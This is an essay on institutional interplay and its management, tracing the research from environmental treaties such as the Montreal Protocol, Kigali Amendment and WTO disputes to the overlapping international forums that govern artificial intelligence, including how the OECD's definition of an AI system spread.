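# Institutional interplay management and the coordination of international AI governance forums

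## How one international institution affects another: the research of 1996 to 2008

Institutional interplay, also called institutional interaction, is one international institution's influence on the development or effectiveness of another. Political scientists took up the subject in the 1990s, when environmental treaties had become so numerous that hardly any worked alone. A rule that protects the ozone layer may help or harm the climate, and a free-trade rule may limit what ozone and climate treaties can do. Interplay management is the deliberate effort to steer such influence. The same questions now arise for artificial intelligence, which the OECD (an organization of mostly rich democracies), the United Nations, national AI safety institutes and several other bodies all deal with. But the concepts, and most of the evidence behind them, come from the study of environmental governance.

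### Institutions and regime complexes

An international institution, or regime, is a set of rules and procedures that states have agreed on for one policy area, with or without an organization to run it. Examples are the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the Montreal Protocol of 1987, a treaty under which states phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. In *Institutional Interaction in Global Environmental Governance*, the political scientists Oberthür and Gehring (2006) confine the term to institutions that states have negotiated, because states can use only those to make changes they have jointly decided on. Each such institution usually has its own decision-making process, so the delegates who decide about one treaty tend to meet separately from those who decide about a related treaty.

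By the early 2000s there were more than two hundred international environmental agreements. States had concluded about one a year until the 1970s and about five a year from the 1980s. As Gehring and Oberthür note in *Exploring Regime Interaction* (2004), states usually set up each agreement separately to address a particular problem, and they have fairly ordinary reasons for doing this instead of expanding existing ones. A small group agrees more easily than a large one, which is why several regional agreements banned trade in hazardous waste before the global Basel Convention took up the idea. Sometimes an existing body is too slow for some of its members. In the 1980s, the states around the North Sea created a series of ministerial conferences solely to speed up work on marine pollution, which an older commission with nearly the same members already covered. Ministries within the same government,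 such as those for trade, farming and the environment, also prefer different forums.

The result is often a regime complex, which *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (Raustiala and Victor, 2004) defines as "an array of partially overlapping and nonhierarchical institutions governing a particular issue-area". The paper examines the ownership of seeds, plant extracts and plant genes. Five institutions were involved, none ranked above the others: a convention on the rights of plant breeders, the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), a network of crop research centres with large gene banks, the WTO's agreement on intellectual property, and the Convention on Biological Diversity.

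This arrangement changed how states behaved. In 1983 developing countries used the FAO, where they held a majority, to declare all plant genetic material a common heritage open to everyone. The United States took its case for patents to the trade negotiations instead, where it could offer access to its market in return. This is forum shopping, or choosing the institution most likely to give the result one wants. By the mid-1990s the biodiversity convention and the WTO agreement contained rules that partly undercut each other. Broadly the same states belonged to both, but environment ministries had dominated one negotiation and trade ministries the other. International law has no general ranking of treaties that would settle such a conflict, so according to Raustiala and Victor, governments first tried to resolve the contradictions through interpretation. Where that failed, they took the contradictions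 up in the next round of talks, so new rules in a regime complex are always shaped by earlier ones. The FAO's members eventually negotiated a whole new treaty to deal with the contradictions.

### From types to pathways

Oran Young, an American political scientist known for work on the polar regions, offered an early classification of these relationships. Young (1996), in *Institutional linkages in international society*, distinguished four types:

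- Embedded institutions rest on principles much broader than themselves. The world trade regime presupposes the sovereignty of states, and nobody can understand its rules without that background.
- Nested institutions sit inside a wider and less detailed arrangement on the same subject, as the Multi-Fibre Arrangement on textiles sat inside the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the WTO's predecessor.
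- Clustered institutions are bundles that negotiators put together on purpose, even where the contents have no compelling need of each other. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea is a package of this kind.
- Overlapping institutions have separate purposes and run into each other anyway. For a time the trade restrictions of the Montreal Protocol worked poorly because the product codes of the World Customs Organization did not single out goods containing the restricted chemicals.

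The customs example comes from Stokke's *The Interplay of International Regimes* (2001), which also explains why Young's list works poorly as a general taxonomy. Scholars had coined the four terms for different purposes. "Clustering", for instance, described a bargaining tactic, and only "overlap" was introduced mainly to explain whether institutions work. A list compiled this way is likely to miss some kinds of interplay, such as those that affect how governments turn an international promise into changed behaviour at home.

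In 1999 a research programme whose steering committee Young chaired added a distinction between horizontal and vertical interplay. Horizontal interplay takes place between institutions at the same level, such as two global treaties. Vertical interplay takes place between institutions at different levels, as when a national law that centralizes control over fishing or forests disrupts a village's rules for managing them. Stokke doubts that findings about villages and municipalities apply to relations between states and treaties, because authority works so differently in the two settings.

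The programme also distinguished between functional and political linkages. Two institutions have a functional linkage when the problems they address are connected in nature or in the economy, regardless of what anyone intends. The standard example is chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that destroy ozone and trap heat. By phasing them out, the parties to the Montreal Protocol also helped the climate. But some firms replaced CFCs with fluorinated gases that spare the ozone layer but warm the planet, so the treaty also made the climate regime's task harder. A political linkage exists when governments decide to treat separate institutions as parts of a larger whole. The members of the climate regime did so when they chose the Global Environment Facility to run its financial mechanism, because this fund does the same for the biodiversity convention.

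This distinction is intuitive, but it does not work well as a classification. Gehring and Oberthür (2008), in *Interplay*, a review of the field, point out that the two categories leave cases out. The tension between WTO rules and environmental treaties that restrict trade comes from deliberate policy rather than from nature, yet no government designed it. The categories also overlap. The 1999 programme gave the European protocols on sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and volatile organic compounds as an example of functional linkage, although all of them belong to one convention and so are parts of a larger whole. Stokke adds that "functional" covers two different difficulties: pollution from one activity that damages another, and two sets of rules that contradict each other about the same activity. A negotiator would have to handle these differently.

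Stokke's alternative starts from how institutions influence behaviour in general. Utilitarian interplay changes costs and benefits. For example, a Norwegian-Russian programme paid for a better treatment plant for liquid radioactive waste in Murmansk, which removed one obstacle to Russia's acceptance of a global ban on dumping such waste at sea. In normative interplay, the rules of one institution strengthen or weaken the felt obligation to follow those of another. Ideational interplay is learning, as when the precautionary principle (roughly, that states should act against a serious risk before the science is certain) spread from the ozone regime to fisheries. States that had accepted the principle for ozone were not obliged to accept it for fish. All three types can occur with or without deliberate management.

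### Four causal mechanisms

Gehring and Oberthür develop this idea further by distinguishing the source institution, which exerts influence, from the target institution, which is affected. They then ask whether the influence affects the target's decisions, the conduct of the people and firms the target tries to govern, or directly the thing it is meant to protect. They call interplay synergy if it helps the target and disruption if it harms it. They break complicated situations into single cases, each with one source, one target and one causal path.

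Cognitive interaction works through knowledge. The source institution must produce something new, such as a scientific report or a method for dealing with states that break the rules. Someone, such as a diplomat, a secretariat or a campaign group, then brings it into the target institution's negotiations, where it changes some negotiators' preferences and, through them, the decision. The two institutions need not share members or subjects, because most treaties must handle monitoring and enforcement. For example, the negotiators of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change used the Montreal Protocol's compliance system as a model. Sometimes the source institution deliberately starts the process by asking for help, as the parties to the convention on trade in endangered species did when they asked the World Customs Organization to adapt its codes. Such a request requires a shared subject, and it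 normally succeeds only if it places no burden on the target.

Gehring and Oberthür expect cognitive interaction to produce synergy, since members adopt a model voluntarily and only if they find it useful. Stokke is less sure, because a ready-made solution may crowd out a better one where circumstances differ. This objection seems fair, since negotiators may adopt a model that they wrongly think is useful.

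Interaction through commitment depends on promises. States accept an obligation in the source institution, the obligation changes what they want or can accept in the target institution, and the target's decisions shift. For this to happen the two institutions must share at least some members, or nobody in the target would be bound, and at least part of their subject matter, or the promise would have no bearing there. Whether the result is good or bad for the target depends on how the two institutions differ:

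- If they have the same aims but different members, synergy is likely. The European Union's network of protected nature sites led to a similar network under the Bern Convention, a wider European treaty on wildlife.
- If they have the same aims and members but different instruments, synergy is likely again. Ministers at the North Sea conferences made political promises, which the same states later wrote into binding treaty law and EU law, with stronger means of enforcement.
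- If their aims differ, disruption is the normal result, and members need to settle which institution governs what. The WTO exists to remove obstacles to trade, while the Cartagena Protocol regulates trade in genetically modified organisms to protect the environment of the importing country.

In behavioural interaction, the source institution induces governments, companies or citizens to act differently, and their new conduct makes the target institution more or less effective. This can happen without the target's members deciding anything or even noticing. The two fields, and the actors in them, must be close enough to affect each other. For example, the Kyoto Protocol gave states an incentive to plant fast-growing trees that absorb carbon, and plantations of a single species can displace the varied forests that the biodiversity convention is meant to preserve. Here too, the interaction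 tends to produce synergy when the institutions share aims and disruption when their aims differ. The manufacturer that replaces CFCs with a gas that warms the climate would be another example.

Impact-level interaction requires no change of conduct in the target's field. In Gehring and Oberthür's stylized example, cod eat herring, so an institution that successfully protects cod will reduce the herring that another institution is trying to protect. The interaction requires only that the ultimate objects of the two institutions depend on each other, and the nature of that dependence determines whether the effect is helpful or harmful. The dependence need not be permanent. For example, economic growth currently raises greenhouse gas emissions through transport, but new technology might one day break that connection.

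These mechanisms are models that Gehring and Oberthür derived from theory and believe to be exhaustive. They say that evidence cannot prove such models right or wrong. It can show how often each pattern occurs and what effect it has.

### The 163 cases

The evidence comes from a project funded by the European Community, which four research institutes in Germany, Britain and Norway carried out between late 2000 and early 2003. The researchers began with eleven core institutions: six international ones, including the climate regime and the WTO, and five EU directives on matters such as water, air quality and wildlife habitats. They wanted politically important institutions that covered a range of environmental subjects and that experts expected to interact significantly with others. For each core institution, they then looked for all significant cases of interplay, including those that had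 never attracted political attention. They preferred short and obvious causal chains and left out impact-level interaction, because tracing it requires long chains of natural science. They coded every case against a common list of criteria, which yielded a database of 163 cases.

About half of these were behavioural interaction and about 40 percent were interaction through commitment. The remaining tenth or so were cognitive interaction, which may be an undercount, since learning often leaves no trace. A clear majority of all cases created synergy, and only about a quarter resulted in clear disruption. This finding partly corrected the view of earlier writers, who had worried about "treaty congestion" and mostly studied well-known conflicts.

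Oberthür and Gehring found, however, that interplay supported effective governance in more than 80 percent of cases where both institutions belonged to environmental policy, but that most cases were disruptive where one institution belonged to another field, such as trade. The overall share of synergy therefore depends heavily on how many cases of each kind are in the sample, and a project that had started from eleven economic institutions might well have found a different share.

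States also responded differently to good and bad effects. Members took some collective action in most of the disruptive cases, but did nothing in roughly 80 percent of the synergistic ones. Gehring and Oberthür report that in about 30 percent of all cases, members enjoyed a benefit but left potential for further improvement unused. They attribute the difference in response partly to psychology, because people react more strongly to a threatened loss than to a possible gain, and partly to politics, because conflict leaves somebody aggrieved who will press for change and synergy does not.

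These figures show that synergy is common and that looking only at famous disputes gives a distorted picture. Oberthür and Gehring state that their sample is not statistically representative and that they make no claims about fields beyond international and EU environmental governance. They expect deliberate disruption to play a larger part in more competitive fields such as security. The data are also limited because the same specialists identified and coded the cases. Since these specialists started from institutions already known to interact, the database cannot show how often two institutions coexist without affecting each other.

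The large share of EU law also matters, because EU directives share a legislature, a court and the European Commission, and two global treaties have nothing comparable. This can explain at most part of the synergy, however. The authors report that synergy also dominated between international institutions, though disruption was somewhat more frequent there.

A count of cases also gives a small convenience the same weight as a serious conflict. Gehring and Oberthür concede that very little was known about how large the effects were. They nevertheless conclude that fragmentation, the division of one policy area among many institutions, may be a strength, and that what officials deplore as duplication is often a sign of effective governance. The North Sea example supports this conclusion, since the political conferences and the binding treaty each did something the other could not. But the database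 does not support it as a general claim, because the project only compared cases of interplay with one another, not a divided policy area with a unified one.

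## Managing the overlaps: the framework of 2009 to 2011 and its record in environmental treaties

The research on 163 cases showed that states often react when one institution disrupts another, but it did not classify their reactions systematically or assess which ones work. In 2009, Oberthür proposed a framework for classifying and judging these reactions. *Managing Institutional Complexity* (Oberthür and Stokke, 2011) collected studies of climate, fisheries, biodiversity and Arctic governance to examine how states and other actors can improve synergy and avoid disruption, and what makes sets of overlapping institutions emerge and change.

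### What counts as management

The 2009 definition of interplay management covers deliberate efforts by any actor, in any forum, to address and improve interplay and its effects. *Interplay Management* (Stokke 2020) still defines the term in almost the same way. Unlike interplay itself, management requires someone to be aware that one institution influences another. It can begin before a conflict arises, as when negotiators expect a clash with trade law and draft their treaty to avoid it. Deliberately refusing to let another institution influence one's decisions also counts.

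The definition leaves open how closely institutions should work together. In this it differs from the deliberate "clustering" that Young described and from proposals for a World Environment Organization that would oversee the scattered treaties. Coordination takes time and money, and every institution involved has to consent, which gives opponents of a measure another place to block it. An institution that acts alone needs only the agreement of its own members. Oberthür therefore treated the value of coordination as something to find out case by case, and distinguished four levels at which management can take place:

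- Overarching management takes place above the institutions concerned. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969, for example, contains general rules for treaties that collide. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) also works at this level, though only within environmental policy.
- In joint management, the institutions communicate with each other and may agree on common rules. The conventions on climate change, biodiversity and desertification have had a Joint Liaison Group for this purpose since 2001.
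- In unilateral management, the members of one institution decide by themselves how to deal with another. Many treaties contain savings clauses, which specify how the treaty relates to other agreements.
- Autonomous management is the work of single governments, companies or campaign groups. A government might apply a trade restriction that an environmental treaty requires but that sits uneasily with WTO rules. Other governments must then either tolerate the restriction or bring a WTO case, which might end in a ruling that permits it.

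"Unilateral" here means that one institution acts alone, even though nearly two hundred states may take such a decision together. A state acting alone belongs to the autonomous level.

At each level, actors can work in two modes. In the regulatory mode they set rules about substance, such as which treaty prevails, or about procedure, such as a duty to consult the other institution first. In the enabling mode they share knowledge and build capacity, for instance by paying for studies or training officials. Many efforts combine the two.

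"Improving" interplay also requires a standard for what counts as better, such as less conflict, lower costs or more justice between countries. The 2009 assessment used a demanding environmental standard, under which decisions should give the environment a "principled priority", though not an absolute one. A trade official using free trade as the standard would grade many of the outcomes differently on the same evidence.

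### What the 2009 assessment found

Most management was unilateral. The parties to the climate and biodiversity conventions dealt separately with the problem of forests planted only to absorb carbon, and the WTO and the environmental treaties mostly settled their relations through separate decisions. Where institutions had the same aims, governments used one to advance the other when an opportunity arose, but nobody searched for such opportunities systematically. Secretariats routinely attended and reported to each other's meetings, but they had neither the mandate nor the money to look regularly for useful models elsewhere.

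Joint bodies exchanged information. The Joint Liaison Group discussed how to implement the three conventions but had few links to the meetings where governments took decisions, and the WTO's committee on trade and environment also mainly kept the two sides informed. Oberthür knew of no case in which such a body had produced significant joint decisions. Such cases may have existed, because the assessment relied on published case studies and had no count of management efforts comparable to the 163 cases of interplay.

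The pattern has a plausible explanation, however. When two ministries of one government disagree, they negotiate knowing that the cabinet can decide for them. Two treaties have no such authority above them, so a side that would be worse off under a joint solution can decline it, and more information about the problem does not change this. Joint management therefore suits institutions whose aims are already compatible. Where their aims diverge, somebody has to set the boundary between their jurisdictions, which calls for the regulatory mode.

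General international law had helped little with drawing such lines. Under the customary rules, the later treaty prevails over the earlier one and the more specialized treaty over the more general one. But it is often hard to tell which treaty is later or more specialized, and no court had the authority to decide most disputes between them. UNEP lacked the resources to do much.

Oberthür nevertheless saw the greatest potential for improvement in the statutes of individual institutions and in general international law. For example, states could amend the Vienna Convention, or even the UN Charter, to require every international institution to consult the competent environmental bodies before important decisions. A stronger UN environmental organization could help connect environmental treaties with each other but would have limited influence over trade bodies. The argument is weakest on general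 law, the level with the poorest record. States have kept overarching rules weak for decades and have no obvious reason to strengthen them. Oberthür acknowledged the political constraints but held that they should not stop anyone from working out what would be needed.

In *Conclusions* (2011), the closing chapter of their volume, Oberthür and Stokke speak of "decentralized interplay management in an evolving interinstitutional order". The phrase fits the earlier findings. Any order among environmental treaties has grown out of many separate decisions, and no body is in charge of the whole.

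### Fluorinated gases, from Kyoto to Kigali

The gases that replaced CFCs show how this can work over a long period. When states concluded the UN climate convention in 1992, they limited most of its commitments to greenhouse gases that the Montreal Protocol did not control. This was unilateral, regulatory management, in which the climate negotiators drew a boundary and left CFCs to the ozone treaty. This exclusion did not cover hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which firms were beginning to use as substitutes. HFCs do not harm the ozone layer, so the Montreal Protocol did not restrict them, and its fund helped factories in developing countries to adopt them. In 1997 the Kyoto Protocol included HFCs among the gases whose emissions industrialized countries had to limit, and so discouraged a product that the Montreal Protocol encouraged.

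The next step was joint and enabling. The scientific and technical panels that advise the two regimes prepared common, non-binding assessments of the gases in 1999 and 2005, which gave both groups of governments the same account of the available alternatives.

Meanwhile, the Kyoto Protocol had given factories a reason to make more HCFC-22, an ozone-depleting refrigerant that the Montreal Protocol was supposed to eliminate. Under Kyoto's Clean Development Mechanism, companies in developing countries could earn tradable credits by reducing emissions. Some did so by destroying HFC-23, a by-product of making HCFC-22. Each tonne counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the credits could be worth far more than the cost of destroying the gas. The Kyoto parties recognized the danger in 2005, and new factories remained ineligible for the credits, which was unilateral management in the regulatory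 mode. The European Union barred the credits from its carbon market starting in 2013, which was autonomous management in the same mode.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol also acted in 2007, when they brought forward the phase-out of HCFCs and asked their fund to favour substitutes that do less harm to the climate. This was again unilateral, and it combined a rule with financial help. Two years later Micronesia and Mauritius, island states with much to lose from rising seas, proposed that the ozone treaty should cover HFCs. The United States, Canada and Mexico made a similar proposal. China and India resisted for years, arguing in part that a gas harmless to ozone belonged under the climate convention, where developing countries had lighter obligations. An important change came in 2013, when the American and Chinese presidents agreed, outside both institutions, to work together on reducing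 HFCs through the Montreal Protocol. In the framework's terms, this was autonomous management by two powerful states.

In October 2016 the parties to the Montreal Protocol adopted the Kigali Amendment, under which countries are to cut their production and consumption of HFCs by more than 80 percent over about three decades. Rich countries started first, and the treaty's fund pays for much of the cuts in poorer ones. Projections at the time were that the amendment would avoid up to half a degree Celsius of warming by 2100. The amendment also states that it does not exempt HFCs from commitments under the climate treaties, so the climate regime still covers emissions of these gases while the ozone regime controls how much industry makes and uses.

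The decisive step was again unilateral and regulatory, which supports the 2009 assessment. But the joint scientific work probably made that step easier, because by then few governments disputed the effect of the gases on the climate. The case also shows how slow decentralized management can be. Nineteen years passed between Kyoto and Kigali, and in that time companies installed a great deal of equipment that used HFCs.

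### Trade and the environment: two readings

Relations between the WTO and environmental treaties have been harder to settle. WTO members must in principle treat all trading partners alike, but the Montreal Protocol bans trade in controlled substances with countries that neither belong to it nor comply with its rules. Lawyers have long debated whether such a ban would survive a challenge under trade law.

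Gehring (2011), in *The Institutional complex of trade and environment*, describes a movement towards an interlocking structure and a division of labour. On this account, most states belong to both trade and environmental institutions and do not want to be bound by contradictory promises, so even governments that disagree about where the boundary should lie have an interest in having one. Each institution then adjusts to the other through its own decisions. WTO case law offers some support. In 1998 the WTO's appeal judges accepted that the United States could in principle restrict shrimp imports to protect sea turtles, but they objected to the way it treated different exporting countries. In 2001 they accepted a revised version, after the United States had made serious efforts to negotiate an agreement with the countries concerned. Governments thus learned that a trade restriction is easier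 to defend if they have first sought an international solution. Environmental negotiators could work within that condition, while the WTO continued to guard against disguised protectionism.

In *Regime Conflicts and Their Management in Global Environmental Governance*, a chapter in the same volume, Zelli (2011) asks which institution prevails in a conflict, and why. Zelli calls a conflict latent when two sets of rules contradict each other on paper, and manifest when governments appeal to different institutions to support opposing positions. In 1995, for example, the Canadian navy seized a Spanish trawler outside Canada's 200-mile zone. Canada cited the catch limits of a regional fisheries organization, and Spain cited the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. An institution prevails if governments prefer to negotiate the contested issue there, its rules on that issue become broader and stricter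 than its rival's, and other institutions adopt its approach.

According to Zelli, which institution prevails depends on the power of the countries behind each one and the strength of the knowledge that supports its approach. Power and knowledge take effect through management, which includes negotiations, treaty changes and joint committees. These can influence the result, but they "do not genuinely cause such prevalence", because power and knowledge already shape which of them governments choose and how they end. Both causes work best when the conflict is "benign", meaning that governments share a goal and differ only about the means. Powerful countries also need voting rules that do not put them at a disadvantage. If they cannot get their way in either institution, Zelli expects them to go elsewhere.

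Zelli illustrates the argument with climate measures that restrict trade, such as taxes on energy-intensive imports. At Kyoto the EU proposed a binding list of climate policies, but a group led by the United States defeated it. The EU and Switzerland also wanted a clause in WTO law that would give certain environmental treaties priority. A coalition led by the United States, together with most developing countries, blocked it. The trade talks that began at Doha in 2001 covered only binding rules in existing environmental treaties, so they excluded the climate measures. When the United States became dissatisfied with the climate regime in general, it left the Kyoto process and helped found smaller forums that promoted voluntary measures compatible with trade law.

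Expert knowledge supported a different approach but had little effect. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments, suggested a multilateral agreement on trade-restrictive measures, but no agreement followed. The panel had regular access to the climate negotiations, but the WTO had no comparable channel for scientific advice, and its committee on trade and environment did not let outside experts take part directly in its discussions.

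The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because they draw on different treaties. The treaties on ozone, hazardous waste and endangered species included trade restrictions early on, and the WTO has largely accommodated them. Governments never wrote such restrictions into the climate treaties. The shortage of open disputes is poor evidence for either reading, since it could mean that the institutions have found a workable boundary or that environmental negotiators avoid anything that might provoke a WTO case. Oberthür considered the balance between trade and environmental treaties an achievement for the environmental side, but still thought that WTO law had a chilling effect on negotiations.

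The Cartagena Protocol on genetically modified organisms is harder to explain by power alone. The United States, a leading exporter of such crops, never joined it, and the WTO had the advantage of regulating the field first. Oberthür and Gehring nevertheless found that the protocol showed "surprising strength" in using the room trade law had left. They also say that the resulting balance of jurisdictions reflects existing power relations, which concedes part of Zelli's point. Power seems to have limited what the protocol's supporters could obtain without determining the exact boundary between the two jurisdictions.

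Zelli's chapter is also limited because it uses the climate and trade example as an illustration, which cannot test the theory, and Zelli lists rival explanations, including the influence of secretariats, business and better arguments. Kigali would make a useful comparison. The ozone and climate regimes share the goal of protecting the atmosphere but differed about the means, so their conflict was benign, and the solution came after the two largest economies had agreed on it. This fits Zelli's expectations. But the agreement also needed a suitable institution with a working fund, and power alone does not explain why one was available.

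Zelli also warned that such conflicts change as power and interests shift. Since January 2026, imports of steel, cement and several other goods into the EU have carried a charge for the carbon emitted in making them. The EU introduced this charge without the multilateral agreement that the climate panel had suggested, and the WTO's dominance on this issue looks less secure than it did in 2011.

### Later tests and criticism

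Research after 2011 focused more on the limits within which managers work. Zelli, Gupta and van Asselt (2013), in *Institutional Interactions at the Crossroads of Trade and Environment*, examined trade-related climate policies, forests as carbon stores, and trade in genetically modified organisms. In all three, they found that the idea of protecting the environment through market mechanisms and economic efficiency shaped how the institutions affected each other. This idea dominated even though important actors contested it. Management that looks neutral may therefore favour solutions that already suit the trade regime.

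Oberthür and Pożarowska (2013), in *Managing Institutional Complexity and Fragmentation*, returned to genetic resources, the field in which Raustiala and Victor had first described a regime complex. In 2010 the members of the biodiversity convention adopted the Nagoya Protocol on access to these resources and the sharing of profits from them. They explain the result by the participants' interests, power and existing commitments elsewhere. Defenders of the existing arrangement were strong, so the protocol mostly clarified and consolidated the relations between the institutions and changed them little. Two of the approaches apply here, because the protocol was unilateral management in Oberthür's sense and the distribution of power limited what it could achieve.

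*Institutional Interplay in Global Environmental Governance* (Elsässer, Hickmann and colleagues, 2022) is the broadest review of this research. It covers 81 articles on interplay published in one specialist journal between 2001 and 2021, along with important work from elsewhere, and concludes that interplay management remains understudied. Two of its five authors, Oberthür and Sikina Jinnah, had helped to develop the research. The review finds that where interplay management has taken place, it has mainly promoted learning and help between institutions, which agrees with the 2009 assessment.

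Jinnah's own work concerns treaty secretariats, the small permanent staffs that prepare meetings and keep records. In theory they only serve governments. As Elsässer and colleagues summarize the findings, secretariats are especially good at managing overlaps when governments have weak preferences or when few others could supply the same expertise. This qualifies the idea that joint management achieves little, because a liaison group that takes no decisions may still have influence if its members draft the documents from which governments later work. That influence is likely to end where governments have strong preferences, as they do in the conflicts that most need a solution. In *United Nations Beyond the State?*, Elsässer (2023) argues that the secretariats of the climate, biodiversity and desertification conventions have become actors with their own agendas, despite narrow mandates and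 small budgets. They reach out to each other and to cities, companies and campaign groups, partly to raise governments' ambitions.

The growing role of such groups exposes a gap in the framework, which Oberthür built around negotiated treaties and their organizations. *Institutional Interlinkages* (2020) points to the many clubs of states, private certification schemes and mixed-membership forums that now deal with environmental problems, and asks how far existing concepts can capture the links between them. A certification scheme has no conference of parties that could take a unilateral decision in the framework's original sense, and a company can join or leave it without breaking any law. Elsässer and colleagues found too little research to say whether more interplay of this kind helps or hinders environmental protection.

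## AI forums multiply, and researchers describe a regime complex: from 2019

Most AI forums differ from the classic model of a treaty with a conference of parties. Outside EU law, governments agreed on only one binding text about AI in general between 2019 and 2024. The other texts they agreed on were non-binding recommendations, codes and declarations.

### How the forums arose

On 22 May 2019, ministers from the OECD's member countries adopted its *Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence*, the first intergovernmental standard on AI. It contains principles for trustworthy AI that respects human rights and democratic values. In June, the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes China and Russia, welcomed principles drawn from the Recommendation. This gave wording negotiated mostly by rich democracies the support of governments outside the OECD.

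The Global Partnership on AI took longer to set up. Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI in 2018, the United States blocked it at the G7 in 2019, and the talks moved to the OECD, as Cihon, Maas and Kemp recount in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020). The US government later saw such a body as a way to limit China's influence over AI rules. Fifteen founding members launched the partnership in June 2020 to bring together experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. They based it on the OECD Principles and placed its secretariat at the OECD.

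UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, reached many more countries when its 193 member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. *Global AI governance* (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024) reports that fewer than a quarter of them had worked with UNESCO to put its proposed policy tools into practice.

New initiatives came faster in 2023, after ChatGPT had made powerful AI systems familiar to the public. The G7 started the Hiroshima Process, which in October produced guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. China announced its own Global AI Governance Initiative the same month. In November the United Kingdom held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including China, agreed to commission a scientific report on the state of the technology.

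The only binding text is the Framework Convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which the Council of Europe adopted on 17 May 2024. The Council is a human rights organization that is separate from the EU and has more members. Eleven non-member states, including the United States and Japan, joined the negotiations, as did representatives of the EU, the OECD and UNESCO. The convention's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) lists earlier texts that the negotiators took into account, including the OECD Principles, the UNESCO Recommendation, the Hiroshima documents and the EU's AI Act. The list proves that the negotiators knew these texts, but not that the texts changed the treaty. There is much stronger evidence of influence on one item, the treaty's definition of an AI system.

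### How the OECD's definition spread

Every law on AI has to specify what it covers. The European Commission's draft AI Act of 2021, which the IAPP's *International Definitions of Artificial Intelligence* reproduces, defined AI as software developed with one or more of the techniques listed in an annex. Such a list needs updating whenever engineers change their methods. The OECD's definition instead describes what a system does. The version of 8 November 2023 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that, for explicit or implicit objectives, infers from its inputs how to produce outputs, such as predictions, content or decisions, that can influence a physical or virtual environment. It adds that systems differ in their autonomy and in how far they adapt after deployment.

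DailyAI reported at the time that the European Parliament had agreed to use the OECD's definition before the OECD finished revising it. The final AI Act, which the Parliament passed in March 2024, dropped the list of techniques and uses almost the same words as the OECD, though it moves autonomy and adaptiveness into the main sentence. The Council of Europe's treaty is even closer to the OECD's wording, and its main change is that outputs "may" rather than "can" influence an environment.

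The Council of Europe explains the treaty drafters' choice by citing the quality of the work by the OECD and its experts, the need to harmonize terms internationally, and the advantage for countries that must apply several AI instruments within one legal system. It also acknowledges that the treaty's account of an AI system's life cycle, from design to retirement, was inspired by the OECD.

Of Gehring and Oberthür's four mechanisms, cognitive interaction fits this case best. The source institution produced something new, its representatives took part in the target's negotiations, and the target adopted the wording voluntarily because its members found it useful. The OECD's Recommendation is not binding, so the negotiators had no obligation to follow it. Their third reason also suggests some interaction through commitment, with the AI Act rather than the OECD as the source institution. Once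 the EU was writing the definition into binding law, its member states had a strong interest in a treaty that did not contradict it.

The OECD and the EU probably influenced each other. The Commission's 2021 draft listed "content" among the outputs of AI, but the OECD's original 2019 definition did not. The OECD added the word in 2023, when systems that generate text and images had become prominent. It may have taken the word from the Commission's draft or arrived at it independently.

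The spread of the definition was also partly deliberate. In a statement on its revised Principles, the OECD presents its definitions as a basis for international interoperability, meaning that companies and regulators can work with different national rules without starting afresh in each country. Under the 2009 framework, the OECD, the EU and the Council of Europe each managed the interplay unilaterally, because each decided on its own text and no joint body negotiated a common definition for them.

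The result is modest synergy. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) credits the OECD Principles with a significant role in regulation and policy in the EU, Japan, Canada and Latin America. Common wording can still cover very different rules. All G20 members support fairness in AI, for example, but Roberts and colleagues point out that the EU moved to ban facial recognition while China permits systems that recognize a person's ethnicity. Definitions are easier to share than rules because they establish what a law covers without determining what it requires.

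### One central body or many

As the forums multiplied, researchers argued about whether there should be so many. Cihon and colleagues sought guidance in the history of trade, environmental and other institutions. They define centralization as placing the governance of an issue under the authority of a single umbrella body, and they treat it as a matter of degree.

Two considerations favour a central body. First, it would have more political power. The WTO, for example, is powerful enough to have a chilling effect on environmental treaties. Whether such power is desirable depends on whose rules the body would enforce. Second, it would cost less to take part in. Separate forums duplicate secretariats, compete for scarce machine learning experts and hold meetings all over the world, which poorer states and civil society groups struggle to attend.

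Two other considerations count against centralization. First, central institutions are slow to build and can be brittle. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree on tariff cuts of 26 percent, while the trade round that began in 1986 took 91 months to reach 38 percent among 125 parties. The comparison exaggerates the effect of size, because the later round also covered services and intellectual property. A central body can be brittle because companies that want to capture it have only one target, and if it fails, governance fails on every issue it covers. Second, strict rules deter participants. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change weakened its legal obligations so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but the United States later left.

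Forum shopping and policy coordination could each favour either a single body or separate institutions. Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons, frustrated by slow talks under a UN weapons convention, threatened to take the issue elsewhere, as campaigners against landmines had successfully done. But powerful states and companies can use the same tactic to delay or weaken rules. A single body avoids conflicting mandates, though separate institutions sometimes coordinate by adjusting to each other. Cihon and colleagues cite the long conflict over HFCs as an example of what happens without a central authority, though decentralized management eventually ended it.

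They conclude cautiously that a well-designed central body could be beneficial, but that a bad one that governments cannot get rid of might be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They therefore recommend monitoring whether the existing forums' rules conflict, whether the forums take steps to complement each other, and whether they fill gaps on their own initiative.

In 2023 the idea of a central body became popular. Three founders of OpenAI proposed an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency for the most capable systems, and the UN Secretary-General supported the idea. Klein and Patrick replied in the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the problems were too varied, and relations between the major powers too difficult, for one organization. They want several linked institutions to build scientific understanding,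 set standards, share the benefits of AI and protect collective security. Membership could vary with the task, so a small coalition might act quickly on one issue while the whole UN handled another. Non-binding agreements could come years before any treaty. They concede that such an arrangement leaves gaps and duplication and gives dissatisfied states room to found rival bodies. To address this, they propose agreeing on shared principles early and including a wide range of participants where possible, as Britain did when it invited China to Bletchley.

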